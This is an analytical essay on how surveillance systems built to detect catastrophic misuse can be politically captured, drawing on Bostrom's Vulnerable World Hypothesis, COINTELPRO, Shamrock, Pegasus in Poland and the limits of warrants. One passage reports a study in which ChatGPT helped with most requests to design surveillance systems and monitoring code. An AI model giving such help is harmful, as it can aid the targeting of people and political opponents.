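# Safeguards against the political capture of systems that monitor for catastrophic misuse

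## What is a catastrophe-monitoring system, and what would it mean to capture one?

A catastrophe-monitoring system consists of the people, rules, data and machines that a government or company uses to detect preparations for mass harm, such as a plot to release an engineered pathogen. Police usually start with a crime or a suspect, but a monitoring system searches a large population, almost all of it innocent, for the few people preparing such harm. Interest in these systems has grown with biotechnology and artificial intelligence, because both may let small groups do damage that once took a state. The worry that a government could turn such a system on its opponents is much older. Most of the proposed remedies, such as warrants, courts, inspectors and laws that expire, are also old, though cryptographers have added some newer ones.

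### Bostrom's argument for interception

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for very broad monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce, and he attributes this to luck.

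From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some technology becomes so destructive and so easy to use that individuals or small groups can devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom sets the bar at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the existence of such a technology as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none.
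2. A few people would use it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would have meant over 7,000 people in 2019. He offers no data for that rate, but he does point out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.
3. Punishment does not deter people who will destroy civilisation at high cost to themselves. Secrecy fails because someone else will rediscover the method, and control of materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere.
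4. What remains is to stop the act during preparation, and for that a state must watch its citizens closely enough to notice anybody who begins.

Bostrom also argues that shrinking the residual would help very little. Nobody knows how many willing users it would take for a given technology to devastate civilisation. The number might be one, several hundred or a hundred thousand, and he spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over powers of ten. Halving the residual moves it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, so he puts the reduction in risk at about 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and about 5 per cent if it spans six.

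The argument depends most on the step about materials. If a dangerous technology requires a scarce input, a government can monitor that input instead of the whole population. Bostrom accepts this and suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and a small number of closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA. His argument supports universal monitoring only in the worst case, where there is no scarce input to monitor. Universal monitoring would also do little about wars between states, for which he proposes stronger global governance.

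Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the worst case might demand, and says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions and upload continuously. AI algorithms classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When they flag something, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Citizens may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while AI tools and human supervisors check the officers for abuse.

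He writes that the whole world could live under continuous monitoring for less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year. People often quote this condition as his estimate of the cost. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was slightly over 1 per cent of output at market exchange rates and under 1 per cent after adjusting for local prices. He expects the cost to fall because cameras, storage, computing and AI analysis keep getting cheaper. Expertise may be getting cheaper too. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, including designing systems and writing monitoring code. This is evidence about what the model will answer, but it does not establish that the designs would work or how much they would save.

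Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would probably pay for itself through regular law enforcement. That use is in tension with the narrow purpose he claims for the system, which is to suppress activities "very strongly disapproved of by a very large supermajority of the population". Some ordinary crimes, such as murder, meet that standard, but drug possession and unlicensed marches do not. To stay within that purpose, police would have to leave both alone even though they already held the footage.

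Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether to build any of this. He concludes that the danger is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he deliberately says little about the drawbacks because he thinks readers know them. Critics sometimes miss this. When a reader objected to the wording of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against the proposal, its writer conceded the point. Bostrom does suggest that a state might have to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". William Binney, a former official of the US National Security Agency, had earlier warned in *Wired* of a "turnkey totalitarian state", as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2012), a digital-rights group, reported when the agency was building a vast data centre in Utah.

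### The partial systems that exist now

No American or European government runs anything like the Panopticon, but narrower systems are in daily use. Intelligence agencies carry out bulk interception, collecting communications without first naming a suspect and then searching them, which may affect millions of people (Ní Loideáin 2021, *Bulk Surveillance*). Many companies that make DNA to order compare the sequences customers request with those of dangerous pathogens. AI companies monitor the use of their models for attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks.

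These systems differ greatly in how useful they would be to someone seeking power. A ruler could learn almost nothing about the opposition from a record of DNA orders, but a great deal from an archive of private messages. The archive's stated purpose is also much broader, because agencies collect the messages for foreign intelligence in general.

### What capture means

Capture is the use of a monitoring system to hold or gain political power, or for other ends outside its stated purpose. It includes a president reading his rivals' messages and a police force using a terrorism database to find people with unpaid fines. Discussions of AI risk tend to treat catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power as separate dangers. Windows on Theory's blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen* (2026) does so, while allowing that they can occur together. Monitoring connects the two,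 because a government that builds a monitoring system reduces the danger of misuse but adds to the danger of concentrated power.

A system can fall to capture by three routes, which differ in who does the turning.

The least dramatic is mission expansion by officials, who gradually use a power for purposes other than the one that justified it. This can happen without anyone wanting to seize anything, because officials have a tool that works and a problem it would help with. Sometimes the legislature does the expanding, in public. Section 702, the part of US surveillance law that allows collection of foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants, relies on a legal definition of foreign intelligence. Congress widened that definition in 2024 to include the international drug trade, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and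 Securing America Act* explains. The agencies had only recently begun to use the new authority when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the federal body that reviews such programmes, reported on it in 2026, so there is little to judge it by yet. But because the change was lawful, anyone looking for mission expansion has to compare a power's use with the purpose that first justified it, not just the purpose in the current statute.

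Capture can also mean that the people lawfully in charge of a system use it to target opponents. A minister or agency head can point the system, without modifying it, at critics, journalists or a rival party. This may not even break a rule if the rules cover "extremism" and let the official decide who counts as an extremist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that surveillance could help stop bioterrorists and groups plotting a coup, but could also help those in power lock in their views. A government that fears losing office has a strong incentive to treat an ordinary opposition campaign as a coup plot, and the tools for catching plotters would work equally well against the campaign.

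Finally, those in power can remove the overseers. They can dismiss an inspector, leave seats on a review board empty, or pass a law that takes away a court's jurisdiction. This is easy to miss because no one's privacy suffers immediately, but afterwards nobody is left to object to anything else. Bostrom's vignette is weakest here. His supervisors would catch a freedom officer who spied on an ex-wife, but they would be little use against a government that appoints both the supervisors and the officers. He does recognize that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, the incumbents might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, also worries that AI-assisted surveillance could let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule.

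Opinions differ on how likely all this is. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, regards the Panopticon as an extreme solution, but he is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He presents this only as an impression. He also finds it encouraging that most surveillance regimes developed with little outside oversight, because it means nobody has seriously tried the obvious improvements. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more pessimistic. He argues that totalitarian rule turns some people into would-be destroyers, so a captured system could enlarge the group it was meant to stop. His central illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and he gives no count of real attackers, so the effect may be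 real but small.

### Collecting, querying and acting

Agencies handle data in stages, and a rule that governs one stage may not govern the next. Collecting means obtaining and storing data. Querying means searching data the agency already holds, often using a selector, which is an identifier such as an email address or phone number. Acting means doing something to a person as a result, such as arresting them or refusing to ship their order.

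According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *UK's Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divides bulk interception more finely, into four stages: the initial interception and storage, the application of selectors, the examination of the results by analysts, and the later retention and use of the final product. The court held that the intrusion grows as the process moves through these stages. That is surely right for the person whose email an analyst reads, but the risk of capture seems to me to follow a different order, because a new government can lift limits on searching stored messages overnight but cannot search messages that the agency never kept.

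Section 702 shows that a strict rule on collecting data may not restrict how the data is later searched. According to the US government's *FISA Section 702 Booklet*, agencies may target only specific foreigners overseas, and never an American. But when an American writes to one of those foreigners, the message enters the database too. Penn CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the accusation of domestic spying to this "incidental" collection and to the FBI's later searches of it. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, quotes the oversight board's finding that tens of thousands of queries related to civil unrest broke the rules between November 2020 and December 2021. A query can break the rules through carelessness, so the figure does not prove a political motive, but it shows how often lawfully collected data can be searched improperly.

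Safeguards also differ in timing. Under prior authorisation, someone outside the agency must approve the use of a power beforehand. Under after-the-fact review, a court or inspector examines how the agency used it. Prior authorisation can prevent a wrong, but the person deciding hears mostly what the agency chooses to present. A reviewer can compare the agency's claims with its conduct if the agency kept honest records, but by then the person affected may have lost a job or spent months in prison.

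Prior judicial approval and later review both work less well for catastrophe monitoring. A judge who approves a search normally has a named suspect, but monitoring a whole population starts without one, so she can approve only the programme in general or the individual queries that come later. Review after the event comes too late if the agency wrongly held back and the attack succeeded. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights faulted the British regime for its lack of independent authorisation and asked for "end-to-end safeguards" that apply at every stage.

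### Which safeguard blocks which route

- Warrants and courts work mainly against the targeting of opponents, because an official has to give a judge some ground other than politics. A warrant that states its purpose also slows mission expansion.
- Inspectors and auditors read the records of what an agency did, and are best placed to notice mission expansion. They can expose the targeting of opponents as well, for as long as they keep their posts.
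- Divided keys stop a single person in charge from targeting opponents. Under a threshold scheme, a set number of key-holders must act together before anyone can read the data. If the holders belong to separate institutions, removing one overseer does not open the archive.
- Structured transparency, which Bostrom proposes, means designing the system so that each party learns only what its legitimate task needs. Its target is mission expansion. One version, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), would use AI monitors and wipe their memories.
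- Sunset clauses end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. They force a fresh look at mission expansion, and they put a time limit on a government that has removed its overseers, if the legislature is still free to refuse.
- Transparency reports, in which agencies and companies publish figures on demands for data, let outsiders notice a surge in targeting or the silence that follows the removal of an overseer. A gag order, a legal ban on revealing a demand, can defeat them. Some companies respond with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret demand, and hope that readers will notice if it disappears.

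## How have monitoring powers been turned to other uses?

The two best-documented American cases come from the Church Committee, a US Senate committee under Senator Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. A third American case comes from court statistics, and two European cases come from spyware scandals in Poland and Greece. Most of these cases involve either expanding monitoring beyond its original mission or targeting opponents.

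### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of covert FBI operations against domestic political groups between 1956 and 1971. The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name a misnomer, because counterintelligence means working against hostile foreign services and the FBI was working against Americans. The five programmes targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, black nationalist groups and the student-led New Left. Officials said the programmes were meant to protect national security and prevent violence. The staff found that they were also meant to maintain the existing social and political order.

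The FBI also acted against the people it watched. Field offices proposed actions, and headquarters approved or refused them. Agents then sent anonymous letters, spread false stories that a member was an informer, or contacted employers to get people fired. Headquarters approved more than 2,300 such actions.

Some targets of the FBI's COINTELPRO programme were violent, above all the Ku Klux Klan, and that made the programme easier to defend inside the Bureau. But officials decided which groups each category covered, and they put the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's nonviolent organisation, under black nationalist "hate groups". The FBI also bugged King's hotel rooms and in 1964 sent him a tape with an anonymous letter, which he understood as urging him to kill himself.

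COINTELPRO, the FBI's programme of covert operations against domestic political groups, began to come to light in March 1971, when burglars took files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended the centralised programme within weeks, though he left room for similar operations case by case. Lawsuits and then a Senate investigation revealed the rest.

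J. Edgar Hoover was lawfully in charge of the FBI when it targeted opponents, but he chose most of them himself, and no election depended on them. An agency head can capture a monitoring system to serve his own idea of order without instruction from the government of the day.

### Shamrock and Minaret

Under Shamrock, three telegraph companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams that entered, left or crossed the United States. The program grew out of wartime censorship, and its original aim was to obtain the coded telegrams of foreign governments. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* dates it from August 1945 to May 1975, while the committee's summary volume gives 1947 as the start. Nobody sought a court warrant at any time during the program.

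The archive became much more useful for other purposes in the 1960s, when the companies began to supply magnetic tape, which a computer could search for particular names and addresses. By the last years, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

Some of the names came from a second programme. Since the early 1960s other agencies had given the NSA "watch lists" of people whose international communications they wanted, at first travellers to Cuba and possible threats to the president, and later suspected drug traffickers. In 1967 the Army asked whether foreign governments were behind the protests at home, and agencies began adding anti-war and civil rights activists to the lists. The NSA chartered this work in 1969 under the name Minaret, and left its own name off the resulting reports.

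At a public hearing recorded in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, said the agency's watch lists had held about 1,650 American names in all between 1967 and 1973, around 450 of them on the drugs list. He said the agency had issued roughly 3,900 reports over the same period. A declassified NSA history later showed that two senators on the committee, Frank Church and Howard Baker, had also been on the watch list.

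The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, told the NSA in 1973 to stop supplying such reports to the FBI and the Secret Service. The public learned of both programmes only in 1975. L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer assigned to investigate the NSA, describes in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* how hard it was to get information from an agency regarded as the most secretive of them all. The secretary of defense closed Shamrock in May 1975, when the investigation was already under way.

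Shamrock is an almost pure case of mission expansion. Minaret started the same way and ended in the monitoring of critics, but nobody had to propose spying on the opposition at any step, because each agency only added names to an existing list. The intrusion also came at the query stage, since the NSA already had the telegrams when the Army's question arrived. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that officials often never considered whether such programmes were legal, and at other times set the question aside because they thought national security exempted them.

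### Delayed-notice search warrants

Officers with an ordinary search warrant normally announce themselves and leave a copy. A delayed-notice warrant, often called "sneak and peek", lets them enter secretly, look around without taking anything, and tell the occupant later, normally within 30 days. Congress wrote this power into statute in the USA PATRIOT Act, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

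Judges reported 11,129 requests for delayed-notice search warrants in the year to September 2013, 6,480 for new warrants and 4,649 for extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. Terrorism was the offence in 51 requests (about 0.5 per cent) and drugs in 9,401 (84 per cent). Terrorism's share was almost the same in 2016, at 71 of 15,241 requests.

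Requests for delayed-notice search warrants nearly tripled between 2013 and 2020, to 31,116, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) reports that fewer than 250 terrorism investigations used these warrants in 2020. Even if each investigation had its own warrant, they would account for at most 1.3 per cent of the 19,462 warrants that judges granted. By 2023 requests had fallen to 26,315, and drug cases still made up 72 per cent of the warrants, according to the office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

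The growth from the early years is harder to measure. EFF counts 47 such searches between September 2001 and April 2003, but searches and requests are different units, and one investigation can produce a warrant and several extensions. Not every warrant involves secretly entering a home, as investigators have also used the power to locate fugitives with devices that imitate a mobile phone mast.

It is debatable whether this counts as mission expansion. The statute has always covered evidence of any federal crime, and some courts had tolerated covert searches of suspected drug laboratories before 2001. Supporters of the law could also point out that officials never spoke only of terrorism. One defence of the power, quoted by EFF, mentions "serious criminal conduct" alongside the war on terror. However, Congress passed the provision as part of its response to the September 11 attacks, and a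 bill for secret searches in drug cases would probably not have passed as quickly on its own. Use of the power has expanded beyond the purpose that first justified it, but lawfully, mildly and with a judge's approval each time.

This case also differs from the others in how outsiders found out. In 2005 Congress required annual public counts of delayed-notice searches by offence, so anyone can check what the power is used for. Individual searches are less visible, and the Congressional Research Service found few reported court cases on these warrants since 2006. People need notice of a search to challenge it, so Witmer-Rich argues in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) that notice is part of what makes a search reasonable under the US Constitution, and that covert searches are presumptively unreasonable.

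### Spyware in Poland and Greece

Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and gives the operator access to its messages, files and microphone. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau acquired it while the Law and Justice party (PiS) was in power, between 2015 and 2023, partly with money from a fund meant for victims of crime. PiS says the services used it lawfully in criminal investigations.

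A commission of the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, began investigating the use of Pegasus spyware in January 2024 and adopted its final report in October 2026. It concluded that buying Pegasus and using it against the government's opponents were illegal. According to UA.News' *Sejm commission approves report concluding Pegasus was illegal*, the commission also found that the services lacked the required security accreditation, and that nobody had told the courts about all of the program's capabilities. The finding about the courts matters most for safeguards, because judges in Poland had to authorise surveillance in advance, and on the commission's account they did so without knowing everything the program could do.

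The known victims of Pegasus spyware in Poland include Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician whose phone the operators hacked during the 2019 election campaign, and Roman Giertych, a lawyer for the family of Donald Tusk, now prime minister. Tusk says the previous government spied on him too, even while he was president of the European Council. Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus* cites a narrower account from the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in which the spyware was on his lawyer's phone and never on Tusk's own.

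It is unclear how many people were improperly monitored. The justice ministry had earlier put the total number of people monitored at nearly 600. In December 2026 the justice minister told the Sejm that prosecutors had identified 44 injured parties and nine suspects, as the German site netzpolitik.org reported in *Ehemalige Minister für Überwachung verantwortlich*. If the 44 were all the improper targets, they would be about 7 per cent of the total, and the other 550 or so might have been ordinary criminal suspects. But the investigation was unfinished, so the true share could be much higher.

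If the findings hold, the Polish case is another example of monitoring powers being used against political opponents, and unlike COINTELPRO it directly involved an election. The findings should be treated with caution because the commission's members are politicians, and only six were present to adopt the report, all voting in favour. The commission named four former officials as politically responsible, including the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, and sent 11 notifications of possible crimes to prosecutors, but neither step is a conviction. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, said in naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?* that the report should lead to changes in the law, a point that the argument between the parties tends to draw attention away from.

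The Greek case is less clear, because the government has always denied buying the spyware involved, Predator. In 2022 it emerged that somebody had tried to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, and that the national intelligence service had separately tapped his calls with a prosecutor's approval. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, called the tap legal but wrong. The head of the service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned. Greece's data protection authority later identified 87 people who had received messages carrying Predator. In July 2024 the Supreme Court prosecutor's office said it had found no link between Predator and any state agency, and it pursued only private individuals. It is therefore established that a state service monitored an opposition leader, whatever its reason, but official findings do not attribute the Predator attacks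 to the state.

Greece also comes closest to the third route, the removal of overseers. In 2021 parliament barred the independent authority for communications privacy from telling people, even afterwards, that the state had monitored them on national security grounds. Greece's highest administrative court found the ban unconstitutional in 2024. While the ban lasted, someone in Androulakis's position had no official way to learn of a tap.

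### How often does this happen?

These cases can't be used to estimate how often monitoring powers are abused, because they are famous for having gone wrong. An estimate would require a list of all monitoring powers, including those that officials used properly for decades and nobody wrote about. Many powers have produced few known abuses. Nielsen's impression that the big technology companies and the NSA have done surprisingly little harm to individuals is consistent with this, though victims of a secret programme would find it hard to correct that impression.

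Evidence of both the use and misuse of monitoring powers is incomplete, partly because of secrecy. An agency may have to keep quiet about a plot it foiled, and an official about an improper request they refused. Sometimes the agency itself lacks the figures. Just Security, a US law and policy site, points out that the FBI failed to track all its searches for Americans' communications under Section 702 in 2024 and 2025, so nobody knows the total or the share that broke the rules.

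The Church Committee came closest to surveying this misuse, because it examined the main agencies as a whole. It found more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters, Army files on about 100,000 Americans, and tax-agency files opened for political rather than tax reasons on some 11,000 people and groups. This suggests that misuse was normal for such agencies in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and not the work of a few bad officials. Congress responded by creating the FISA court and permanent intelligence committees, so the findings do not apply directly to the present, but they give some idea of how such agencies behave with almost no outside oversight.

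COINTELPRO ran for 15 years before the burglary exposed it, and Shamrock for nearly 30 before the Senate found it. If delays like that are still common, an abuse that began in 2015 could easily be secret today, so a clean recent record would be weak evidence of good conduct. Spyware may be easier to catch, since it can leave traces on the phone. In 2021, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab identified the 2019 infection of Giertych's phone. Interception on a cable or at a telephone company leaves nothing for the target to examine.

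These cases can show how capture happens. Minaret began with a list and a plausible question from another agency. In Poland, if the commission is right, court approval did not prevent capture. Designers of safeguards can use both lessons, however common such cases are. But none of the systems described here existed only to prevent mass killing, so their history is a poor guide to how often officials would misuse something as narrow as DNA order screening.

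## Can judicial warrants control a system that watches everyone?

A warrant is a judge's written permission for a particular search. In the United States, the rules come from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches. Its drafters were reacting to general warrants, which had let British officials search more or less any house they liked. Warrants can do a good deal to control the later stages of a catastrophe-monitoring system, when officials want to identify or arrest someone. They do much less to control the initial scan of the whole population, mostly because of the numbers involved.

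### What a warrant does

An officer who wants to search a house swears to a written account of the evidence, and a judge with no stake in the case decides whether it is enough. The standard is probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a careful person to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. American courts refuse to put a number on this, but judges have done so in surveys. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites a 1982 survey in which 166 judges put probable cause at about 45 per cent certainty on average, with answers from 10 to 90 per cent, and a 2016 survey of 124 judges in which the average was just under 50 per cent.

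The warrant also limits the search. Officers looking for a large stolen television may not go through small drawers. The occupant normally learns of the search and can challenge it afterwards, although people whose records the police obtain from a phone or internet company rarely find out.

All of this assumes a suspect, which a monitoring system does not have when it starts.

### The arithmetic of rare events

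Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, or one person in a million. A remarkably good detector might catch 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a plotter. The flag raises the odds nearly a thousandfold, but a judge who wants something close to even odds should still refuse a warrant on the flag alone.

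The obvious remedy is to test the flagged people again. If the second test is as accurate as the detector and independent of it, about 594 people remain, and half of them are plotters, which is roughly the proportion the surveyed judges asked for.

| List | Plotters | Innocent people | Chance that a listed person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 300 | 299,999,700 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
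| Flagged by the detector | 297 | about 300,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Also flagged by an independent check | 294 | about 300 | about 1 in 2 |
| Also flagged by a check that repeats 1 per cent of the detector's false alarms | 294 | about 3,000 | about 1 in 11 |

Independence is a demanding condition. It means that an innocent person whom the detector has wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the check. A vaccine researcher who orders cultures of a dangerous virus, for example, also reads papers and writes to colleagues about it, so software that looks at purchases and software that looks at messages will both flag her for the same reason. If engineers train both programs on the same few past attacks, the programs will tend to make the same mistakes. A human analyst isn't independent either if he knows that the computer has already flagged her. The last row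 of the table shows how little overlap it takes to spoil the result.

These figures also depend on the number of plotters, which nobody knows. If there were 30, only 1 in 11 people left on the list after the independent check would be guilty. The 0.1 per cent error rate is for a single run. A detector that ran every day and made fresh mistakes each time would flag nearly a third of the innocent population within a year.

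Bostrom supposes that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The detector's list holds about a thousand innocent people for each plotter, so it would fail even that standard. The list that remains after an independent check would easily meet it. It therefore matters a great deal at which stage someone has to justify going further.

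### Where to require a warrant

The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerns a small version of this problem. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police's only suspect was an unidentified figure on camera who seemed to be talking on a phone. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google recorded the locations of the more than 500 million people who had turned on its Location History service, updating them about every two minutes.

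The police obtained phone data from Google in three steps. First, Google supplied anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. The police then picked out some of those phones and received two hours of their movements, including any beyond the 150 metres, still without names. Finally, they narrowed the list again and asked for identities. According to Jacobs, in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, this narrowed the search from 19 phones to three names. One of them was Okello Chatrie, who pleaded guilty.

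The justices held, six to three, that the police conducted a search when they acquired his location data, so the police would normally need a warrant. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid at every step. A system that monitors for catastrophic misuse could require a judge's approval at any of four similar points.

Requiring a warrant **before collection** gives the strongest protection against capture, because a later government cannot search records that nobody kept. It also makes universal monitoring impossible, as no judge could find probable cause against 300 million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of being a plotter. A judge could instead approve the programme as a whole, which is roughly the FISA court's role under Section 702 and close to what European human rights law requires of bulk interception. A company can go further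 than a warrant requirement by not holding the records itself. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

A warrant can be required each time an agency searches data it already holds. If the query concerns a named person, the judge can assess it like any other warrant application, and an official who wants to look up an opposition politician has to state a reason, even if it is false. Congress has debated for years whether to require this when FBI agents search Section 702 data for Americans. A query for a pattern, such as everyone who bought two particular chemicals, is harder to judge because it has no named target. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, quotes Chatrie's lawyers, who warned that the police could draw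 a geofence around a church, a political rally or a gun shop. A judge might well refuse a warrant for the rally, but she would have to work out from a map and a time that the rally was the target. Warrants for everyone who typed a certain search term raise the same difficulty, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out.

**Before a name is revealed.** Requiring a warrant at this point suits catastrophe monitoring best, because the software can narrow the list before a judge reviews anyone. Bostrom's Panopticon could work this way, since it has an option to hide identities. In a note, he also suggests sending anonymised footage of a flagged person to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten vote to investigate. With 300,000 flags a day, the panels would need 30 million viewings, and each citizen would serve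 about once every ten days. Using a judge would take less of people's time, provided that the tests have first cut the list to hundreds.

The weakness is that data without names can still identify people. A phone that is at the same address every night can probably be linked to someone who lives there. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) showed that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. The police in Chatrie's case also chose which phones to follow at each step, without a judge supervising how they narrowed the search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have found the search unconstitutional for that reason.

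A warrant could be required before officials act on what the system finds. Existing law already covers much of this, since police generally need a warrant to search a home. Requiring a warrant at this stage hinders monitoring least and protects people against wrongful raids. But it is a poor defence against capture, because officials can do a lot of harm with information alone, as the FBI did when it sent anonymous letters under COINTELPRO without needing a judge's approval.

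Going to a judge takes time, and the delay could be serious if a plotter is hours from releasing a pathogen. The usual answer is an emergency exception. Under the US wiretap statute, senior officials can authorise an interception at once when somebody is in immediate danger of death, as long as they apply to a judge within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the law treats the interception as unlawful. This works because such emergencies are unusual. In a system built to detect mass killing, every flag looks like an emergency, and about 999 of every 1,000 flags from the detector described above would be false. If a single flag could trigger the exception, it would in effect remove the warrant requirement.

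### How carefully judges look

A judge deciding on a warrant normally hears only from the police, since telling the suspect would defeat the purpose. The best evidence about how judges review warrant applications comes from ordinary police warrants in Utah, where an electronic system records when a judge opens and decides each application. De Figueiredo and colleagues examined 33,465 applications from 2017 to 2020. Judges eventually approved 98 per cent of them. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. After allowing for the applications' length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

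The approval rate alone proves little, because officers who expect scrutiny have a reason to bring only strong cases, and even a very effective judge might then approve almost all of them. The short review times are stronger evidence of weak scrutiny. Some judges were also 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than colleagues in the same district, which suggests that the outcome depended partly on which judge was on duty. Utah is only one state, but a much smaller American study from the 1980s found a median review time of two minutes and twelve seconds.

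The speed of review matters more when an application rests on a detector's flag. At three minutes each, 300,000 applications would take 15,000 hours of judges' time. A large country could manage that, but its judges would approve nearly every false alarm, and they might never notice. de Figueiredo and colleagues found no routine arrangement for telling judges whether a search they had approved turned up what the police expected. A judge could therefore approve a thousand warrants, only one of them successful, and think the system was working. It would take little effort to report the results back to judges and to print the detector's measured rate of false alarms at the top of each application.

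Later review corrects few of these errors. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine American counties, defendants succeeded in excluding physical evidence in 0.69 per cent. Even when a warrant is defective, American courts usually admit evidence that police obtained under it in good faith. The trial judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence for that reason.

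Warrants may have protected people partly because they were inconvenient to get. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that having to find a judge and answer her questions discouraged officers from applying unless they were fairly sure of finding something, and that electronic applications have removed this deterrent. Monitoring software could reduce the effort further by drafting the application itself.

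A judge may not catch an official who lies. Investigators found that officers had lied under oath to obtain the Louisville warrant that led to Breonna Taylor's death in 2020, and the judge who approved it reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. Britain requires approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, but a second approver helps only if that person has another source of information. According to Poland's parliamentary commission, the judges who approved the use of Pegasus there had the same problem.

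### Is it a search if only a machine looks?

The law requires a warrant only for a search, so whether the scan needs a warrant depends on whether it counts as a search. Software might scan 300 million people and report on a few hundred, with no human ever reading about the rest.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the Washington Post in 2005 that a computer sifting through private data does not invade anyone's privacy, because the computer is not sentient and its sifting keeps intelligence officers from seeing most of the data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued along related lines in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005) that a search of computer data happens when the data is exposed to human observation. The Supreme Court's drug-dog cases give this side some support. In *United States v. Place* (1983) and *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court held that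 a dog's sniff is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of illegal drugs, which nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a detector that reported only plots to commit mass murder.

The comparison depends on the detector being right. Justice David Souter dissented in the 2005 case partly because drug dogs make mistakes, and he cited tests with false alarm rates between 12.5 and 60 per cent. In the example, almost everyone the detector flags has no plot. Officials learn instead that the person studies viruses, writes thrillers or has been reading about poisons, all of which the law protects.

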